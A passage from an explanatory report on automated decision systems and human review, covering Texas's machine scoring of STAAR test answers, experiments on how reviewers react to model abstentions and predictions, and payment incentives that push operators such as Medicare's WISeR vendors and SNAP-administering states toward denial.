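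Another way to control the workload is to set the threshold as a percentile, for example by sending reviewers the 10% of claims with the lowest confidence. Reviewers then receive a predictable share of the claims. But if a new form makes every claim harder to assess, that share stays the same and the additional errors remain in the automatic decisions.

### How Texas routes written test answers

Texas uses a percentile threshold, reason codes and a random sample to choose which answers on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) go to human scorers. Pupils take these tests from third grade into high school. The Texas Education Agency first mentioned automated scoring to legislators in August 2022, according to The Texas Tribune, and began using it in December 2023.

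*Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), a Fifteenth Court of Appeals ruling on a challenge to the system, describes the constraints on the state. Texas law limits multiple-choice questions to 75% of the available points and requires results within 21 days. In 2024, pupils wrote about 15.8 million answers. The agency estimated that scoring them all by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million.

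The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes that spring's reading and writing tests in detail. Cambium Assessment supplied the scoring engine and also carried out the evaluation. The engine scored all 9,690,388 responses, and people then scored 28.2% of them without seeing the engine's score. The human score always replaced the engine's. The table shows why these responses went to people.

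| Route | Short answers | Essays | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 634,980 (9.8%) | 291,526 (9.0%) | 926,506 (9.6%) |
| Condition code | 103,508 (1.6%) | 118,963 (3.7%) | 222,471 (2.3%) |
| Low confidence | 1,056,934 (16.3%) | 531,613 (16.5%) | 1,588,547 (16.4%) |
| Total | 1,795,422 (27.8%) | 942,102 (29.2%) | 2,737,524 (28.2%) |

Low-confidence responses were those below the 10th percentile. They made up more than 10% of the total because Cambium retrained the engine shortly after the tests, using human scores from the random sample. The old and new versions each flagged about 10% of responses, and the two sets only partly overlapped.

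The confidence measure predicts whether the engine's score for a response will match the final human score. Unlike learning to defer, it does not estimate whether human scorers would be reliable on that response.

### Essays that receive zero with no human reading

A condition code is a reason code for an unusual response. The engine can assign nine of them, and six lead to an automatic zero. The table gives their shares of the 3.2 million essays.

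| Condition | Share of essays |
|---|---|
| Fewer than nine words | 4.7% |
| At least 80% copied from the passage, question or directions | 3.9% |
| A refusal, such as "I don't know" | 1.1% |
| Blank | 0.2% |
| Mainly in Spanish | 0.1% |
| Mostly repeated text | Less than 0.05% |

About 10% of essays (322,000) therefore received a zero that no person had checked. The share was almost 16% for third-grade essays. About 1.8% of short answers (116,000) also received automatic zeros.

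Many of these zeros are probably proper negative judgments. Eight words can be enough evidence that a pupil did not write an essay, and the agency set the rules using data from the previous year. A blank is less clear, because the pupil may have written nothing or the software may have failed to save the answer. An essay in Spanish may show that a pupil took the wrong version of the test. Texas also offers a Spanish version, which only people score, so it already has staff who could read the roughly 3,000 essays with this code.

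The random sample cannot reveal mistakes in the automatic zeros, because the agency removes those responses before drawing the sample. The figures are consistent with this, since the 291,526 randomly selected essays are 9.0% of all essays but 10.0% of those without an automatic zero.

The Texas Education Agency had earlier described a different procedure. In a letter to school districts, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), it wrote that responses with very few words, repeated text or another language went to human scorers. Its *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) also describes human scoring for responses with condition codes. The rules may have changed between the December and spring tests, but a district relying on these documents would have believed that a person had read every very short essay.

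The March 2024 letter offered districts separate counts of blank essays, essays that were "nonscorable" because of a condition code, and other essays that scored zero. A district could use these counts to see whether a rise in zeros came from poor writing or from something else. The offer covered only the December 2023 test, and districts had to request the counts within 11 days.

### What experts found in the other codes

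Responses with the remaining three codes go to expert scorers. The "out of vocabulary" code marks responses with many words that were not in the engine's training data. Experts gave zeros to 97% to 100% of these responses, depending on the question.

The "unusual scores" code covers essays for which the scores from the engine's two internal models differed by more than one point, and very short essays that scored above the minimum. Experts gave a zero for ideas to about 28% of the 29,689 essays with this code. The share ranged from 8% in third grade to 48% in sixth grade. If Texas had given all of these essays a zero, about 21,400 pupils would have lost credit that an expert thought they deserved.

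A third code, "nonspecific", marks responses that the engine predicts a human would also label as unusual. The engine assigned it to 532 fourth-grade essays, and experts gave about half of them some credit for ideas. The other six responses with this code, all from third grade, received zeros.

The agency has suggested it could stop sending "out of vocabulary" responses to people. The published percentages imply that roughly 400 of about 65,000 such responses scored above zero, so experts read more than 160 for each one that earned credit. Ending the readings would save a lot of work, but the agency would no longer notice if good answers began to receive this code, perhaps because pupils were using new words. Reading a 10% sample, about 6,500 responses, would preserve that check.

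### Agreement on low-confidence responses

The low-confidence route selected responses that the engine scored less reliably. The table shows how often two scores were identical. The essay figures are averages across the eight essay questions and two scoring categories, ideas and language conventions. Each of the engine's two models predicts the score of one human rater.

| Scores compared | Random sample | Low confidence |
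|---|---|---|
| Short answers: two humans | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Short answers: engine and human | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Essays: two humans | 66.5% | 54.9% |
| Essays: first model and human | 66.5% | 52.3% |
| Essays: second model and human | 70.6% | 55.2% |

In the random sample of short answers, the engine matched the human score more often than two humans matched each other. It matched less often than two humans did on low-confidence short answers, which supports sending those answers to people.

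The case for sending essays to human reviewers is less obvious. Two people agreed on only 55% of low-confidence scores, about as often as the engine's models agreed with a person, so many of these essays were probably ambiguous to people too. However, the engine's average scores were sometimes higher or lower than people's, while differences between human raters mostly cancelled out. On low-confidence fourth-grade essays, the engine averaged 2.52 out of 6 for ideas and people averaged 2.09. For conventions in ninth grade, the engine averaged 1.83 out of 4 and people averaged 2.27. Human scoring removed these biases, though it left plenty of disagreement about individual essays.

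The engine met all of the state's accuracy targets in the random sample. Cambium's calculation excluded responses with condition codes, about 1% of the sample, and the automatic zeros were never in the sample. The result is therefore good evidence about ordinary responses, but it does not test the rules for unusual ones.

### The dispute over rescoring

Districts can ask for a person to rescore a test. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that Dallas submitted 5,420 tests in 2025, and 35% received higher scores. At one high school, 22 of 59 scores rose, and seven pupils moved from failing to passing their English test, which allowed some of them to skip a remedial class.

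These percentages don't measure the engine's error rate. Districts choose which tests to submit, and the agency told one superintendent that districts usually pick tests likely to gain. Some of the original scores came from people. And because the agency never lowers a score on review, ordinary disagreement can only produce increases.

The spring 2024 data show how much this last rule could matter. In the random sample, the engine's score for ideas differed from the human score on 41% to 51% of essays, depending on the grade. If the human score was higher in half of those cases, a human rescore would raise the ideas score on 20% to 26% of randomly chosen essays. The statewide figure for 2025 is only slightly higher: by the end of July, scores had changed on 28% of the roughly 21,600 tests submitted.

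Third grade is harder to explain this way. Scores rose on 85% of the roughly 450 third-grade tests Dallas submitted and on about 70% of those submitted statewide. In nearly 40% of the Dallas cases, the increase was at least four points out of ten. Careful selection by districts could account for some of this, but increases this large and frequent suggest a specific problem with that year's third-grade scoring. The original condition codes would help show whether the cause was automatic zeros or scores the engine had given to ordinary essays.

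In July 2025, the Fifteenth Court of Appeals ruled for the state and lifted an order blocking the release of school ratings based on the 2024 tests. A group of districts had obtained the order, partly because of doubts about automated scoring. The state's experts had testified that the scoring engine was valid and reliable, and the districts had offered no expert testimony in reply. The chief justice also reasoned that a rescore can show that a person and the engine disagreed, but not necessarily which was right.

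That reasoning fits the low agreement between human raters on difficult essays. It is less persuasive for an automatic zero, because a human reviewer may be the first to evaluate the essay. The ruling also depended on which side had presented expert evidence, so it does not settle whether the engine was reliable on unusual responses.

A rescore costs $50 if the score stays the same. At a 35% success rate, rescoring 5,420 tests would cost Dallas about $176,000, or roughly $93 for each score that rose. The principal of the high school told reporters that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, were unlikely to risk the fee. Whether a pupil's test is rescored therefore depends partly on whether the district will pay.

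### Rescoring requests in 2026

Requests to rescore reading tests rose from 21,620 in 2025 to 64,489 in spring 2026. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that the state raised more than 13,300 scores, about twice as many as the year before. The share of requests that led to a higher score fell to about 21%, which supports the state's argument that districts had been submitting the cases most likely to succeed. But the larger number of increases also shows that districts had left thousands of scores out of their earlier requests that a human reader would have raised.

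Computers had given 58% of the scores that rose, and people the other 42%. People score only about a quarter of responses, so their scores were overrepresented among the increases. But Texas sends people the hardest responses, and districts choose which scores to challenge, so this does not show that people are less accurate than computers.

According to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), which republished Menchaca's article, the state changed the scores of fewer than 0.5% of written responses on the reading tests. More than 3.2 million pupils took the tests, so the 64,489 rescoring requests amount to about one for every 50 pupils. The 0.5% figure therefore covers only the scores the state corrected, and a second reader could change a much larger share.

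In a separate review in 2026, the agency chose which answers to check, so pupils could gain credit without their district requesting a review, paying a fee or knowing that anything was wrong. The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that experts checked answers of a word or a short phrase, which the essay engine does not score. About 27,200 pupils gained credit, or 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams. As an example, the agency said "ferst" was accepted for "first".

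## How reviewers respond when the system abstains

Sending a case to a person adds little if that person just follows the model. Texas hides its scoring engine's result from human scorers, so the result cannot influence them. An operator who shows reviewers more than Texas does has to consider how they will interpret it.

Suppose the lender's model gives an application a score of 0.45 and abstains because the payslips and tax return imply different incomes. The review screen could show the application alone, or it could add a notice that the model abstained, an explanation that the documents conflict, or the 0.45 score. The explanation helps the reviewer see where to look, but the score may sway the reviewer even though the system treated it as too unreliable to use.

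### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers made up the suggestions and their error rate, so the experiment shows that experts can be misled but not how often this happens in hospitals.

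People can also trust a system too little. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review from the French data protection authority, describes forecasting experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred human forecasts with up to twice its error rate. Barot also discusses a study in which bad advice misled doctors whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. She suggests that people may follow advice because they see it before forming their own view. If so, a reviewer should record a decision before seeing the score.

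### Telling people that the model abstained

Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested different messages in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), using photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. They asked 198 people recruited online to judge whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. A model had abstained on all of them, and its withheld predictions were right for half. Each person saw 20 photographs with each type of message. The last two figures in the table are derived from the published averages.

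| What people saw with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| A notice that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | About 56% |
| Both the notice and the prediction | About 59% |

The notice alone worked best, perhaps because people expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder. But each person saw all four types of message, so a photograph without a notice may have seemed easy by comparison, which could explain part of the gain.

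Showing people only the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People already tended to agree with the model on photographs it classified correctly, so a correct prediction changed few answers. On photographs it misclassified, they were close to guessing, so a wrong prediction could change more answers. This is a particular risk with escalated cases, because cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too.

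Bondi and colleagues doubted that the same pattern would appear with other data, tasks or levels of expertise. A more recent experiment with clinicians supports their caution.

### When clinicians treat an abstention as a negative

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. Each condition calls for a different treatment.

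The clinicians first assessed three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw the model's predictions for all three conditions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to replace, and about 89% of those predictions were wrong. The table covers only the conditions with such predictions.

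| | No AI | Misleading predictions shown | Misleading predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. For every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians missed 11 more after an abstention than with no AI. They had all confirmed beforehand that an abstention was not a prediction that the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians interpreted it that way anyway, or that the conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily.

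The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue may have contributed. The share of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 among those who had. Experience with these tools may help, but the study was too small to test this, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

Bondi's participants answered one question about each wildlife photograph, while the clinicians saw predictions for some conditions beside an abstention on others. A benefits screen that shows "confirmed" for identity and residence but "no judgment" for income is closer to the clinical screen. A reviewer might take the missing confirmation of income as a bad sign.

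### Child-welfare staff and erroneous scores

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied what experienced staff did when a real system showed wrong scores without warning. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that calculated a risk score from 1 to 20 using administrative records. If a child's score for the risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, the tool marked the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

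A fault made some database queries return zero whatever the records contained. The tool then calculated a score as if the zeros were true. Most scores were still close to the correct ones, but some were far off, and nothing on the screen showed which ones.

The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done up to December 2017. Staff declined to investigate 34% of all reports marked mandatory, and 43% of those that should not have had the mark. They also noticed when scores were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited the families then offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, and to 15% of the others.

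Staff still investigated 57% of the reports wrongly marked mandatory, although the phone call may have justified some of those investigations. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff caught as many errors as they did because they could open the correct original records and had done the job before the tool existed. The researchers could not test either explanation, and staff who have only worked with a score may do less well.

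The tool also abstained on 7.5% of reports, displaying no score because it had too little information about them. The study excluded these reports, so it is evidence about how staff treat wrong scores but not missing ones.

Recent evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast-imaging simulation in which trainee radiologists changed the patient's management to match a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly. Reading the evidence correctly is therefore not always enough to stop reviewers from following a wrong estimate. The hotline staff's years of working without a score may have mattered more than their access to the evidence.

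### Withholding a prediction or showing it with a warning

Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of handling uncertain predictions when a person makes the final decision. The system can withhold the prediction, or it can show the prediction with its confidence level as a warning, which they call selective friction. They analysed two hypothetical systems under UK law, one for consumer credit and one for moderating social media posts, but did not run an experiment.

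Discrimination law favours showing a low-confidence prediction with a warning over withholding it. An operator accused of indirect discrimination has to show that its confidence threshold is proportionate. Withholding the prediction is hard to justify if a warning would achieve similar accuracy with less harm to the disadvantaged group. If low confidence is so closely tied to a protected characteristic that it acts as a proxy, either method could be direct discrimination, which operators can almost never justify.

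This argument depends on whether warnings work as well, and the evidence is thin. In the wildlife experiment, people were less accurate when they saw both the notice and the prediction than when they saw only the notice, although the notice gave no confidence level. Warnings may also disadvantage the same applicants, because they are meant to slow the reviewer down. Sargeant and colleagues accept that a reviewer could misread low confidence, and that this could make disparities worse.

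Reviewers can work faster when a system shows its uncertainty. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed areas of disease that software had outlined on MRI scans. When the software also showed its uncertainty, average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds and the physicians trusted the outlines more. These changes would be harmful if they led the physicians to overlook errors.

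A better rule might consider how much the prediction would help the reviewer. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define the value of showing information about case x as

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

where r₀ is the reviewer's expected error rate without the information and r₁ the rate with it. If reviewers misjudge 20% of a certain type of claim on their own and 26% after seeing the score, the value is −6 percentage points and the agency should hide the score.

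The value of showing people a model's output varied widely between tasks. Their accuracy fell from 79% to 76% at identifying fraudulent emails when they saw the output, but rose from 77% to 85% at classifying noisy images. Showing the output only for the most uncertain emails never beat hiding it for all of them. Accuracy reached 81% under a policy that was trained to estimate the value of showing the output and could show it for up to 30% of emails. Uncertainty indicates that a case is hard, but not whether the model's output will help. To estimate that, an agency would need decisions on similar cases from reviewers who saw the output and reviewers who did not.

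### Effects on later cases

An abstention can also change how people treat the system's later answers. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people each made eight financial decisions. For one group, the AI replied "No advice available" on two of the first six. Everyone received sound advice on the last two.

Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, 53% accepted the later advice if the AI had sometimes abstained, compared with 38% if it had always advised. Among the others, 68% accepted it if the AI had sometimes abstained and 73% if it had always advised, a difference that could be due to chance. In the two cases where one AI abstained, the AI that always advised recommended an alternative that was no better than the best choice. People who had already chosen well may have found this annoying,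 so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of abstaining.

The mix of escalated cases also affects how accurately reviewers judge them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that models trained on few examples of a category tend to escalate that category disproportionately. They also asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly when half the pictures were smooth, but 62% when 90% were. They were also less accurate on galaxies that were not smooth when those were the majority.

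After a long run of identical answers, people in the unbalanced groups were more likely to switch to a wrong one, perhaps because they expected a more even mix. A benefits reviewer whose queue contains mostly eligible claimants might similarly refuse some because so many approvals in a row seem suspicious. Learning-to-defer methods normally assume that a reviewer's error rate doesn't depend on the other cases in the queue, so they would miss this effect. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven, but they did not test whether this helps.

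### What to put on the review screen

The safest starting point is to hide the withheld score until the reviewer records a decision. The mammography and wildlife results support this, but the noisy-image results show that hiding a useful output can reduce accuracy. Showing the score after the first decision lets the reviewer reconsider, and the agency can count how often a changed decision corrects an error and how often it introduces one.

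Announcing an abstention had mixed results in the experiments. The notice helped people looking for animals, but clinicians who saw one missed more treatments. The wording should therefore make a negative reading as unlikely as possible. The lender's notice could read, "Income has not been assessed. This does not count for or against the applicant." The reviewer would then have to enter a finding on income before closing the case. The clinicians' confirmation did not prevent the extra missed treatments, so the lender should test this wording before relying on it.

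None of these experiments tested the effect of telling reviewers why the system abstained, but the screen should give the reason so that the reviewer knows what to do next. It should also link to the original documents, since a summary built from faulty data would repeat the errors.

Reviewers also need a way to record "cannot assess", and a visible AI answer may discourage them from using it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to an AI answer almost stopped withholding judgment, even when a wrong answer cost them money. If the payslip is missing and the screen shows 0.45, a reviewer may therefore decide without enough evidence.

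## Why systems are pushed toward denial by default

When a reviewer cannot assess a claim, the operator may benefit from denying it. Some operators earn money when they deny. Others face penalties for improper payments but none for wrongful denials. Reviews cost money, and bad approvals come to light more often than bad denials. These four incentives all favour denial. Others can push a system to give an answer of any kind, as when benchmark scoring rewards language models for guessing.

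### What each error costs the operator

Suppose an agency receives a claim for a $4,000 treatment and cannot read the supporting documents. A wrong approval costs the agency $4,000. A wrongful denial costs the patient about as much, but it costs the agency money only if the patient appeals. If one patient in ten appeals and each appeal costs $300 to handle, a wrongful denial costs the agency $30 on average, while a review costs $100.

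The earlier rule for choosing between approval, denial and review gives very different results depending on whose losses the agency counts. Here p is the probability that the patient qualifies.

| | Counting the patient's loss | Counting only the agency's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrongful denial | $4,000 | $30 |
| Deny | p below 2.5% | p below 99.3% |
| Review | p from 2.5% to 97.5% | Never |
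| Approve | p above 97.5% | p above 99.3% |

An agency that counts only its own costs never pays for a review, because a review costs $100 and can save it at most $30. It denies the unreadable claim unless it is almost certain that the patient qualifies. A penalty of $1,000 for each wrongful denial would raise the agency's cost per wrongful denial from $30 to $1,030, and the agency would then review any claim with p between about 10% and 97.5%. But the penalty can apply only to wrongful denials that someone finds.

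### Errors that stay hidden

Auditors usually check payments, so they find wrongful approvals but not wrongful denials. Suppose an agency approves 700 of 1,000 claims, and auditors find that 35 of the approvals (5%) were wrong. Nobody audits the 300 denials, of which 60 are wrong. The agency then tightens its rules and approves 600 claims, of which 12 (2%) are wrong. Its measured error rate has fallen by more than half, but it now wrongly denies 137 claims, and its total errors have risen from 95 to 149.

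A model that learns from its own results can get stuck in the same way. Suppose a lender lends to seasonal fishermen only while at least 90% of them repay, and their true repayment rate is 95%. With 20 loans, there is a 7.5% chance of three or more defaults, which would put the observed rate at 85% or less. The lender would then stop lending to fishermen and never collect the data that would correct its mistake. If it had instead overestimated their repayment rate, it would have kept lending, and the defaults would have corrected the estimate. HMRC's projected savings had a similar weakness, because claimants who never replied counted as successes.

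Appeals uncover some wrongful denials, but most people do not appeal. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*, links to figures for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to government-run Medicare. These plans denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed only one in ten denials, and four in five of those appeals succeeded, or roughly 330,000. People tend to appeal when they have a strong case, so the success rate is a poor guide to the other 3.7 million denials. But even if only one in ten of those was wrong, the uncorrected errors would outnumber the corrected ones.

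### How Medicare's WISeR programme pays for denials

Medicare insures Americans who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Its government-run version rarely required prior authorization (approval before treatment). In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). It covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as spinal injections, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. In each of six states, a private vendor uses AI to help review requests.

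Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026, version dated May 1), the vendor dismisses a request that lacks key information, such as a valid Medicare number for the patient, without considering medical need. This dismissal is close to an explicit abstention. The vendor tells the doctor why it dismissed the request and how to submit a new one, and earns nothing for the dismissal.

If the request can go forward, the vendor either affirms it or issues a "non-affirmation", a refusal to approve the treatment in advance, usually because the treatment does not meet Medicare's coverage criteria. The vendor may also non-affirm a request that contains technical errors or is "otherwise insufficient". A patient whose scan shows no need for surgery and a patient whose scan is missing from the file can therefore get the same result, and the payment rules do not distinguish between them.

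For each qualifying non-affirmation, the vendor can earn 25% of a regional benchmark. CMS bases the benchmark on Medicare's average payment for approved claims for that treatment in the state over the previous 12 months, excluding the patient's share. If the benchmark is $4,000, the vendor can earn $1,000 per qualifying non-affirmation, before adjustments.

| What happens to the request | Vendor's payment |
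|---|---|
| Vendor dismisses it because the Medicare number is missing | $0 |
| Vendor affirms it | $0 |
| Vendor non-affirms it, then affirms a resubmission within 120 days | $0 |
| Vendor non-affirms it, and the doctor never resubmits | $1,000 |
| Vendor non-affirms it and every resubmission | $1,000 |
| Vendor non-affirms it, and a later appeal succeeds | $0, after CMS takes back any payment |

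The fourth row matters most for requests that the vendor could not assess. The vendor gets paid for a non-affirmation unless someone overturns it, even if nobody challenges it. Appealing is also harder than resubmitting, because only a denied claim can be appealed. The doctor must first provide the treatment and bill Medicare, knowing that Medicare will refuse to pay.

Doctors who skip prior authorization face a review after treatment. The vendor asks for the medical records, and if none arrive within 45 days, Medicare's regular claims contractor denies the claim. The vendor can earn a share of the money saved when a claim is denied, and the guide makes no explicit exception for denials that follow an unanswered request.

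### Adjustments and the reported 10% to 20%

CMS makes two adjustments to the basic payment:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount removes savings that Medicare would have made anyway. It equals the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100% for vendors that earn at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for those that earn 60% to 84%, and 90% for the rest. With a discount of 10%, the $1,000 becomes $855 at a multiplier of 95% and $810 at the lowest multiplier.

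Other accounts give the vendors' share as 10% to 20%. Terzo reports up to 20%, as does Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. These figures probably reflect the original contracts. The guide's version history records a change to the payment method in December 2025, just before the launch, but not the earlier rate. The adjustments are a less likely explanation, because the multiplier alone cannot bring 25% below 22.5%, and a net share of 10% would require a discount of more than 55%. The rate to use for 2026 is 25%.

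### CMS's defence

CMS argues that the programme discourages improper refusals. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a licensed clinician must review every non-affirmation, and doctors can resubmit as often as they like and ask to discuss a resubmission with a clinician. The vendor pays for these reviews but can earn only one payment per patient and treatment. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment from a vendor or remove it from the programme.

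Clinician review protects against a model that misreads a complete file. It offers less protection when the file is incomplete, because if a scan is missing, the clinician can confirm only that the request fails to show a need for treatment.

The cost of resubmissions may not do much to deter denials either. Suppose 100 requests each lack a scan report and all 100 patients qualify. The vendor non-affirms them all, 80 doctors resubmit with the report, and 20 give up. If the vendor earns $1,000 for each abandoned request and spends $100 on each extra review, it earns $20,000, spends $8,000, and keeps $12,000. It would have earned nothing by asking for the reports and then approving all 100 requests. Non-affirming them would lose money only if more than about 91% of the doctors resubmitted.

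CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that inappropriate denials will lead to financial penalties. The quality multiplier would cut the $20,000 in this example by at most $2,000, although it would also reduce the vendor's other payments. Removal from the programme is a much stronger threat, if the audits detect the problem.

Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, criticises WISeR but also sets out the case for it as a response to the opposite incentive. Medicare pays for each service, which can encourage unnecessary treatment. KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) cites a government warning that Medicare spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700% in two years. Some refusals under WISeR have probably prevented treatment that would have harmed patients or wasted money.

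Virtix Health, the vendor for Washington State, has also given up possible income. CMS lets vendors exempt doctors whose requests they affirm at least 90% of the time, and lets them set a lower threshold. Virtix's update *WISeR Model* (2026) sets it at 80%. Virtix cannot earn anything from exempt doctors' requests, so a vendor interested only in denials would have kept the 90% threshold.

### The first months of the programme

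The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records and published about 1,000 pages of them in September. EFF (2026) reports that two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more than it approved. Terzo, describing the same release, reports 5,944 denials by two vendors. Rounding can't explain the difference, so neither total is a sound basis for a denial rate.

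The reported approval rates also measure different things. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved initially and 84% after a physician's review. If both figures cover the same requests, physicians approved 22 of every 38 that were not initially approved. Medicare Advantage plans often approve more than 90%, but they review a much wider range of treatments, while WISeR selects treatments that CMS already suspects are overused. In Oklahoma, the head of the vendor Humata told KFF Health News that 88% of requests get an "immediate yes" when the clinical data support approval. That figure excludes requests with inadequate data, so it is not an overall approval rate.

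Delays made refusals and missing answers harder to correct. CMS expects an answer within three days, but EFF found a request that had waited 83 days. At the University of Washington's medical system, standard approvals took three days before WISeR and 15 to 20 days in April, according to figures published by Sen. Cantwell's office.

*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS challenged four of the six vendors. In February, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, and the Arizona vendor had sent none. Both vendors blamed problems with the launch. In March, CMS told Virtix that doctors had received blank or incomplete decision letters, and it questioned the company's pattern of denials. A doctor who receives a blank letter cannot tell which document to send, and the vendor can earn money from an abandoned request. CMS's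 letters don't show that Virtix intended this, and Hanson notes that they don't establish whether any patient lost necessary care.

Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, planned to approve requests by default. About a month before the launch, it told CMS that its software was unfinished and only partly tested, so it would approve every request until the full version was ready. "Auto-affirming is the only path available", it wrote, because CMS had decided not to delay the start. Innovaccer earns nothing from an approval, so this plan gave it a financial reason to finish the software. The plan did not guarantee doctors a quick answer. In March, one of them complained of waiting more than six weeks for a tracking number, which doctors need to schedule the treatment and get paid.

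### What the figures leave out

None of these totals separates treatments that failed Medicare's criteria from requests that lacked evidence. If most non-affirmations were negative judgments, they would support CMS's claim that WISeR reduces waste, but if most were due to missing documents, most of the savings would have come from requests that were never assessed.

Doctors' accounts suggest that reviews sometimes miss evidence in the file and sometimes contradict it. An Oklahoma clinic told KFF Health News that reviewers had asked for images already in the file. A radiologist said that a refusal cited a patient's numbness, although he had recorded four times that the patient had none. Interviews with frustrated doctors cannot show how common either problem is.

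In June, members of Congress wrote to CMS that it had released no comprehensive data (Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene, 2026). They asked for the numbers of affirmed, non-affirmed and dismissed requests, the top five reasons for dismissal, and the share of refusals overturned on appeal. They did not ask for the reasons for non-affirmation, which are needed to tell a refusal on medical grounds from one caused by a missing page. Vendors should already have these reasons, because CMS requires a detailed explanation in every non-affirmation letter.

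CMS could remove much of the incentive by paying only for non-affirmations that rest on adequate evidence. It could also pay vendors for the cost of each review, as it pays its regular claims contractors, according to Hanson. The second option would end the reward for denials, but it would also remove a vendor's reason to look hard for waste.

### Food aid and the penalty for payment errors

Penalties can favour denial even where nobody earns a fee for it. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps Americans with low incomes buy food. States decide who qualifies, and the federal government has traditionally paid for all the benefits. Each year, reviewers check a sample of the households that received them and calculate

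payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) / benefits paid

The US Department of Agriculture put the national payment error rate for fiscal year 2024 at 10.93%, made up of 9.26% in overpayments and 1.67% in underpayments. A state cannot improve its rate by paying everyone too little, because underpayments count. But the sample includes only families that receive benefits, so wrongly refusing an eligible family does not count as an error.

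Reviewers check a separate sample of denials and terminations for wrong decisions and faulty procedures. A state with a high error rate in this sample may have to produce a plan to correct it but owes no financial penalty. Congress used to pay bonuses to states that did well on this measure but ended them in 2018.

The penalty for payment errors was once fairly small. A state whose error rate was well above the national average for two years running could owe 10% of the part of its rate above 6%, multiplied by the benefits it issued. A state with $1 billion in benefits and an 8% error rate could therefore owe 0.10 × 0.02 × $1 billion, or $2 million. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 makes errors potentially much more expensive for states. As enacted, it requires states to pay part of the benefits from October 2027, with a delay for some states with very high error rates.

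| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Cost to a state with $1 billion in benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% | $50 million |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% | $100 million |
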